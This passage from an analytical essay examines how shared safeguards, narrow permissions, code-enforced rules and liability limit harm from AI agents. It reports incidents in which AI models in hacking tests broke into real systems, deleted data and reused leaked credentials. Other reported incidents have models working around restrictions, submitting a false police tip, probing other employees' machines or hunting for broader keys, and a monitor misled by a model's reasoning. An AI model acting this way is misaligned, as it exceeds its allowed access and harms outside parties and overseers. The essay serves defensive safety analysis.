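Narrow keys cut each company's loss from $100,000 to $1,000. The losses would still happen at the same time, but most companies could absorb $1,000. If a thousand companies each lost $100,000 at once, they would compete for the same investigators, and an insurer used to paying ten claims a year might not have the $100 million to cover them.

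A good platform should be able to build a better check than most of its customers can, so suppose the shared one fails only once in a thousand years. With narrow keys, the average loss then falls from $10,000 a year to $1,000. If the companies respond by issuing keys that can do five times as much damage, it rises to $5,000, an offset ratio of 0.44. That is still half the average loss with separate checks. But a year in which the shared check fails now costs $5 million, compared with $20,000 for a very bad year with separate checks, and an offset ratio based on average losses doesn't capture that difference.

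Developers also learn less from a shared check than from separate ones. If each check fails once in a hundred years, a thousand separate checks produce about a hundred failures in a decade, and other companies can learn from them. A single shared check has a 90% chance of lasting the decade without a failure. A developer who issued an administrator's key would probably go ten years without trouble and could easily conclude that the key was safe.

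A broken shared check causes harm only when an agent does something dangerous, and a flaw in a shared classifier may affect only customers who face one kind of attack. Separate checks can fail together if many companies build them on the same model.

### Tests that were online by mistake

To measure how well Claude can hack, Anthropic asks it to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which models doing these tests broke into real outside systems. The prompts said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

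The models also ran without the hacking safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products, as is standard in such tests. Once the isolation failed, only the model's own judgement was left to stop an attack, and that judgement was poor. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

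Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 then used to get into a security company's database. Anthropic doesn't report whether those credentials had more access than they needed.

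All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner but involved four different models, so using a different model gave no protection against the partner's mistake. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. An isolation failure can therefore go unnoticed for months, during which the lack of alarms makes the isolation appear to be working.

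The incidents were rare, however. When Anthropic reported the first three in July, it had reviewed 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may never have been online, so this isn't a reliable estimate of how often a model causes harm once isolation fails. It does suggest that the table is too pessimistic in assuming that every agent does its worst as soon as the shared check fails. Attackers could make that assumption more realistic, because anyone who finds a gap in a shared check can look for other customers with the same gap.

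Anthropic also tested whether its other checks would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The hacking classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor helps much less if the same argument can mislead both it and the model.

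None of this shows that a safeguard led anyone to grant broad access. Anthropic believed these models were offline. That belief probably made people more comfortable running them without their usual safeguards, which is the closest thing here to risk compensation. But the tests were meant to find out what the models could do, and leaving those safeguards on would have defeated that purpose. The incidents do show how harmful it can be to rely on one boundary.

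Isolation doesn't help if testers deliberately give the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute did this, and Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online.

### Two failures at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar failure in July. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal hacking evaluation, again with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to target it.

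OpenAI responded partly by limiting what any one failure could expose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company removed potentially vulnerable services that many jobs had shared and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when no one is using them. It also redesigned its network controls so that a single compromised job or service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. These repairs imply that OpenAI thought too much access had been available, but they don't show how much of July's damage resulted from that extra access.

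A smaller failure followed on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

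Permissions matter most during such a delay because they limit what an agent can do before anyone stops it. An agent that can only read one customer's invoices can do no more harm in two hours than in two minutes, but one with an administrator's key could use that time to work through every account.

OpenAI has since made stopping a model much faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its job. That doesn't include the time people take to decide, but jobs now also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Control Room is itself a shared safeguard, and OpenAI designed it so that the models stop if it fails. Cloudflare, by contrast, planned after its December 2025 outage to let some traffic through unchecked when its own systems fail.

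### Taking the internet away

Both companies then cut their models' access. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also promised better monitoring and more frequent reports, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

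In one of those actions, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. A narrower permission that let Claude read web pages but not submit forms would have blocked the tip even if every monitor had missed it.

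Campbell (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that OpenAI had ended internet access for its most advanced models during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the following month, explains that during research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm.

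OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems. It estimated that monitoring models added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid this expense and delay, so its decision to tighten controls is good evidence that it no longer considered its old arrangements safe enough.

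The companies don't apply these cuts to everything they do. Once OpenAI's staff start using a new model for ordinary work, it can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring at that stage. By default, staff who use its coding agent must also use an automated reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them.

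At that stage, the work explains at least some of the broad access, because a programming assistant that can't see the source code is of little use. From outside, the access could still look like risk compensation because it arrives at the same time as the shared check.

The models in these incidents may be more dangerous than customers' agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that research models may not have finished their safety training. Anthropic also thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to hack anything. The lesson about permissions still applies, because an attacker can target a developer's agent even if its model behaves well.

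### A check that covers only some of the work

A safeguard can also fail customers by being absent where they expect it. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that about a third of Claude's October answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, compared with 14% for all seven. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web.

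If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards can't explain most of the errors, because people using the ordinary website would have had the same problem. Wrong answers about voting are also quite different from dangerous actions by an agent. Still, Anthropic's explanation would worry a developer who had tried Claude on the website and then built a product through the developer interface, assuming the same protections applied to both.

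OpenAI has described a similar gap in its own monitoring. Before the July incident, it focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly the largest training runs and its staff's use of frontier models. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which models above a certain capability can use tools.

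A safeguard can offset much less extra risk if it doesn't cover all of an agent's dangerous actions. At the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's tester study, auto mode's classifier has a break-even multiple of about nine compared with no check. If the classifier covered only 80% of dangerous actions, it would stop about 71% of them, and the multiple would fall to about 3.5. With that coverage, even a perfect classifier would have a multiple of only 5.

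The uncovered fifth of the work also makes compensation more harmful. A developer who trusts the classifier might give the agent one broad key for all of its work. The classifier would still stop most of the extra danger in the covered part, but none of it in the uncovered part.

### When permissions hold

A minor case at OpenAI shows how permissions can limit an agent after a check has missed its misbehaviour. OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which an agent had misbehaved during staff use, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

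In one missed case, the agent noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began exploring other machines belonging to the employee it was working for. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

The agent could explore the first group because it had access to more of its owner's machines than the job seems to have required. If it had had access to only the machine it needed, it couldn't have explored the rest of that group. If all the employees had shared one administrator's account, it might have reached everyone's machines. OpenAI reported no damage, so this isn't an example of excess permissions making an incident worse. But the new safeguards missed both attempts, and the agent got only as far as its access allowed.

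## Which designs and rules keep permissions narrow?

The best argument for having platforms do more of the safety work is that most developers can't do it well themselves. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at IBM broke into two proprietary agent products in 2025. They conclude that securing an agent now takes more expertise than typical developers or users have. They argue that telling developers to build more securely won't fix this, and they want researchers to supply "plug-and-play" tools, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call.

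Both product teams had left much of the work to others. One team, which had built a bug-fixing assistant, said that users who tagged an issue for the agent had consented to anything it then did. This team also assumed that its cloud systems were secure enough because they had hosted ordinary applications before, but the monitoring on those systems didn't flag malicious actions from a trusted internal service. The other team ran a platform for designing agents and imposed few restrictions because it expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent to real use.

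Two products are too few to show how common such assumptions are, though both had gone through stricter review than most open-source agents get. The bug-fixing team also shows the danger of ready-made protection, because it relied on shared infrastructure for a risk that the infrastructure wasn't designed to handle. Another team could make the same mistake by putting an administrator's key inside a hardened sandbox.

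Platforms can reduce this danger by providing ready-made narrow permissions as well as checks. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agents under accounts with strictly limited permissions and restricting each tool according to who is asking and what data is involved. A developer who lacks the expertise to build a classifier probably needs help setting those limits too.

### Keeping commands in front of the classifier

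Anthropic suspends broad permission rules when a user enters auto mode. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` saves a user many clicks in manual mode, but in auto mode it would let every Python command run before the classifier could review it. The suspended rules include blanket shell access, wildcard rules for Python and similar languages, and rules for the commands that package managers use to run scripts. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay active. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does.

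This works for reckless users and for those who have forgotten their old rules, and it barely disrupts their work because the classifier rarely blocks ordinary actions. But Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete, and any rule it overlooks leaves a gap in the classifier's coverage.

### Access that ends with the task

Developers mostly kept the access GitHub gave them, both before and after it made read-only tokens the default, so an agent platform could narrow permissions considerably by starting every agent with almost no access. It can also make credentials expire. If the billing agent answers 40 questions a day and holds a key for two minutes each time, a working key exists for 80 minutes a day, or about 6% of the time, which gives a thief little time to use it. Expiry also keeps excess access that someone granted carelessly from lasting for years.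 However, an agent that goes wrong during those two minutes can still do whatever the key allows, so the key's permissions must also be narrow.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tests a way to narrow an agent's permissions automatically. Before the agent starts, a small model reads the task and predicts which of 15 permissions the agent will need. The study gives the riskiest permissions three times the weight of the safest and measures how much of the total weight each method removes. Limits based on an employee's role removed 27.9%, and adding the task model raised this to 84.4%.

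However, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. With Claude Haiku 4.5 doing the same job, the figure was 11%, but more excess access remained. Neither met the standard the author set before the experiment, which was fewer than 10%. The 84.4% is also somewhat inflated because it includes permissions that the model was wrong to remove. All 600 tasks were invented, for an invented company, and only 100 were used for the test.

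Attackers could also target the model that chooses the permissions. If they can influence the task description, they may get the agent a key with broader permissions, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also points out. A fixed upper limit on the permissions the agent can receive is therefore still useful.

### Taking permissions away to see what breaks

Many agents already have too much access, and their developers may not know which permissions they could remove. *Aletheia* describes a tool that finds unneeded permissions by removing one, running the task again and checking whether the result still passes the same tests.

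In the paper's example, a developer asks a coding agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total` without changing what it does. An instruction file in the project tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first. A model lists the three permissions the upload needs: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the outside computer. The agent does the job once with all three permissions, then three more times from scratch, with a different one missing each time.

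The instruction to upload stays in the file throughout, so only the agent's access changes. With the connection blocked, the agent can't upload, but it can still rename the function and pass the tests, so the rename didn't need the connection. The tool also checks that the agent actually lost some access, since another permission might have allowed the same connection.

The tool flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Harmless files took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 each on average. But every test used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the tool would catch attacks requesting access similar to what the task needs.

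A run that fails without a permission doesn't prove that the permission was necessary, because agents fail for other reasons too. If either of two permissions is enough for a task, each can look unnecessary when removed alone, but removing both would break the task. Wu and colleagues add that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another, so a developer has to test the full range of an agent's work.

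Suppose the billing agent's administrator key lets it read invoices, issue refunds, change bank details and delete accounts. Testing the four permissions takes five runs per customer question, or 250 runs for 50 typical questions. If each question cost as much as one of the harmless files, the bill would be about $11. The developer could then remove all the permissions that seem unnecessary at once and rerun the questions. The test detects needless access whether the developer granted it because of a classifier, a deadline or an old default.

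### Rules written in code

Some limits depend on the details of an action. For example, the billing agent might be allowed to refund only invoices that belong to the customer who is asking. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should write such limits as ordinary code that checks every call. If the rule is right and every call goes through it, the code can make a violation impossible, whereas a guardrail that relies on a model's judgement only makes one less likely.

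Researchers examined the safety and security requirements for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

When the requirements appeared only in the agent's prompt, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one requirement that code could have enforced. Enforcing these requirements in code prevented such violations by design, and the agents completed at least as many tasks. The in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. The airline agent's rose from 68% to 70% with GPT-5, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When a rule blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could often find a permitted way to finish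 the task.

This is strong evidence against relying on a prompt, but weaker evidence against relying on a classifier, because the experiment didn't include one. The experiment also used models older than today's. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 broke the requirements in 20% of runs and GPT-4o in 52%, so today's models would probably break them less often than GPT-5 did. A company that can't tolerate even one wrong refund would still have reason to prefer code.

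Code can't enforce every rule, because it can't reliably check whether an agent has made something up or whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Whoever writes the code also has to know what the rule should be. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical rules because they lacked the medical knowledge to write them. The method suits agents with one well-defined job, like the billing agent, much better than a coding agent that can run almost any command.

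### When ordinary users write the rules

Platforms could ask users to decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

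One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Overreach blocked | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
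| The user, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, with some actions referred to the user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed everything (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They differed from the model group by 14.5 points, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

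The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant requested approval. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. A "never" rule would have blocked every attempt to read private information without stopping any necessary work, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information too.

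The rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything. Their reported sense of control wasn't reliably higher than the other groups', which counts against risk compensation, the possibility that writing rules made them feel protected. Yan also recruited some participants later for the rule-writing group alone, so the groups may have differed from the start.

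In the model group, the model referred all seven kinds of overreach to the user every time, and users approved 46% of these referrals. On platforms that combine a classifier with approval prompts, even perfect detection does limited good if users often approve what the classifier flags.

Developers may write better rules than these participants, who had no real money or data at stake and only four broad categories to work with. Still, the study is a reason not to count "ask" as a limit. A platform could instead default to "never" for anything an agent's job doesn't require.

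### The work that narrow access prevents

Narrow access can stop an agent from doing useful work, and frustrated users may then switch off the protection. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Before auto mode, users who were tired of prompts could either configure a sandbox or bypass permissions. OpenClaw offers detailed controls at several levels, with complicated rules about which takes priority. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may weaken these protections or write rules that don't do what they intended.

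*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging least-privilege systems by the attacks they prevent and also by their wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* mentions two designs that reduce this burden: limits that someone approves in advance, and policies that automatically grant extra access when a task qualifies for it.

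Task scoping reduced exposure by 84.4% in the experiment, compared with 27.9% for role limits. If some companies found task scoping frustrating and went back to granting every permission, the average reduction would still be larger than with role limits unless roughly two-thirds of companies gave up. That threshold would be lower if those companies also turned off other checks.

Hong and colleagues' results suggest that limits keep agents from finishing their work mostly when the limits are wrong. Their rules blocked actions that the agents should never have taken, and the agents still finished their work. The task-scoping model sometimes mispredicted what a job required and removed access that the agent needed.

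An agent that lacks a permission may also search for one. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files for other keys. Auto mode blocks such searches by default. A narrow key and a classifier therefore work well together. The key limits the damage when the classifier misses something, and the classifier makes it harder for the agent to find a broader key.

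### Making wider access cost something

Platforms can also publish their safeguards' miss rates, as Anthropic has done, which may give developers who overestimate a safeguard a reason to keep access narrow. But the rates could also reassure developers who had feared worse. And knowing the rates may not be enough, since drivers who knew the limits of adaptive cruise control still relied on it too much. Nobody seems to have tested whether published miss rates change the permissions developers grant.

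Putting responsibilities in writing helps address confusion about who does what. Eykholt and colleagues complain that AI developers often leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to users who can't fully judge the risks. The *Singapore Consensus* assigns broad duties to developers, deployers and platforms, but a contract could also name the person who must review each credential. The duties should bind platforms too, because in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, a weak requirement that applies only to the downstream company can make the whole product less safe.

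Neither measure does much to deter a developer who understands the risk but leaves customers to bear it. In the earlier example, a shared check has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a failure costs $100,000 with an administrator's key but $1,000 with a narrow one. The broader key therefore adds $990 a year in expected losses. If creating the narrow key costs $400, a developer who pays for all of the losses will create it, but one who pays for none of them will not.

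Liability works less well on companies with too little money to pay full damages, which lawyers call judgment-proof. A start-up with $20,000 can't pay more than that, so the broader key adds only $190 to its own expected losses, and it skips the work.

Liability also doesn't eliminate risk compensation. If a better check fails only once in a thousand years, the broader key adds $99 a year in expected losses, and even a fully liable developer might decide that $400 of work isn't worthwhile for an agent that will run for a year. But that developer would weigh the whole loss, including the customers' share.

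The legal standard also matters. Under negligence, an injured customer has to show that the company took too little care. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), courts tend to compare a company's behaviour with industry best practice. If most companies issue broad keys, a deployer that does the same may look reasonable. Strict liability makes the deployer pay however careful it was, but this could also discourage useful access. A law could instead target needless access, and a test like Aletheia's could provide evidence that an agent didn't need a permission.

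Insurance can restore the start-up's incentive, but it can also create moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay part of each loss, monitor them, or refuse cover unless they take precautions. In the example, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $1,000 a year with the administrator's key and $10 with the narrow one. The start-up would then save money by doing the $400 of work, which it would not under a flat premium.

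There is some evidence that monitoring works. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount, and those who accepted then became 30% safer. An insurer could probably monitor an agent's permissions more easily than someone's driving, since companies can export a list of what each key allows.

But insurers make much less effort with small customers, because inspecting each one costs too much relative to the policy. Insurers can also reduce their losses by helping customers avoid liability, which Trout says sometimes happens in cyber insurance. Trout would require a few leading AI developers to carry large policies for catastrophic risks, and expects little from a requirement covering many developers and deployers. Most companies with a billing agent would fall under the broader requirement. Platforms could make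 inspection cheaper by giving insurers a standard record of each agent's permissions, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

### Remedies that don't depend on how developers react

Published miss rates help reduce risk compensation only if developers overestimate the safeguard. Written duties mainly address crowding out, by making clear which work nobody else will do. Liability and risk-based premiums act on risk compensation more directly, because they make a developer pay for wider access even when it seems safe. They also discourage broad keys that a developer would have issued without any safeguard.

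Narrow defaults, expiring keys, removal tests and rules in code limit the damage from excess access, whatever its cause. They would be worth having even if developers never reacted to safeguards, and the evidence from GitHub and Claude Code suggests that much excess access has other causes. Suspending broad rules also helps whether or not developers react to safeguards, because it ensures that the classifier still checks dangerous commands.

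Firm limits have another advantage if developers do react. Let m be the share of dangerous actions that a classifier misses, and suppose the platform's limits prevent exposure from growing to more than g times its original level. If the miss rate stays the same, the offset ratio can't exceed:

m × (g − 1) / (1 − m)

With a miss rate of 17% and a limit of twice the original exposure, the offset ratio is at most about 0.2. With a limit of five times the original exposure, it could reach 0.82. A platform that enforces the tighter limit can be fairly confident of keeping most of its classifier's benefit, even without knowing how its customers will respond.
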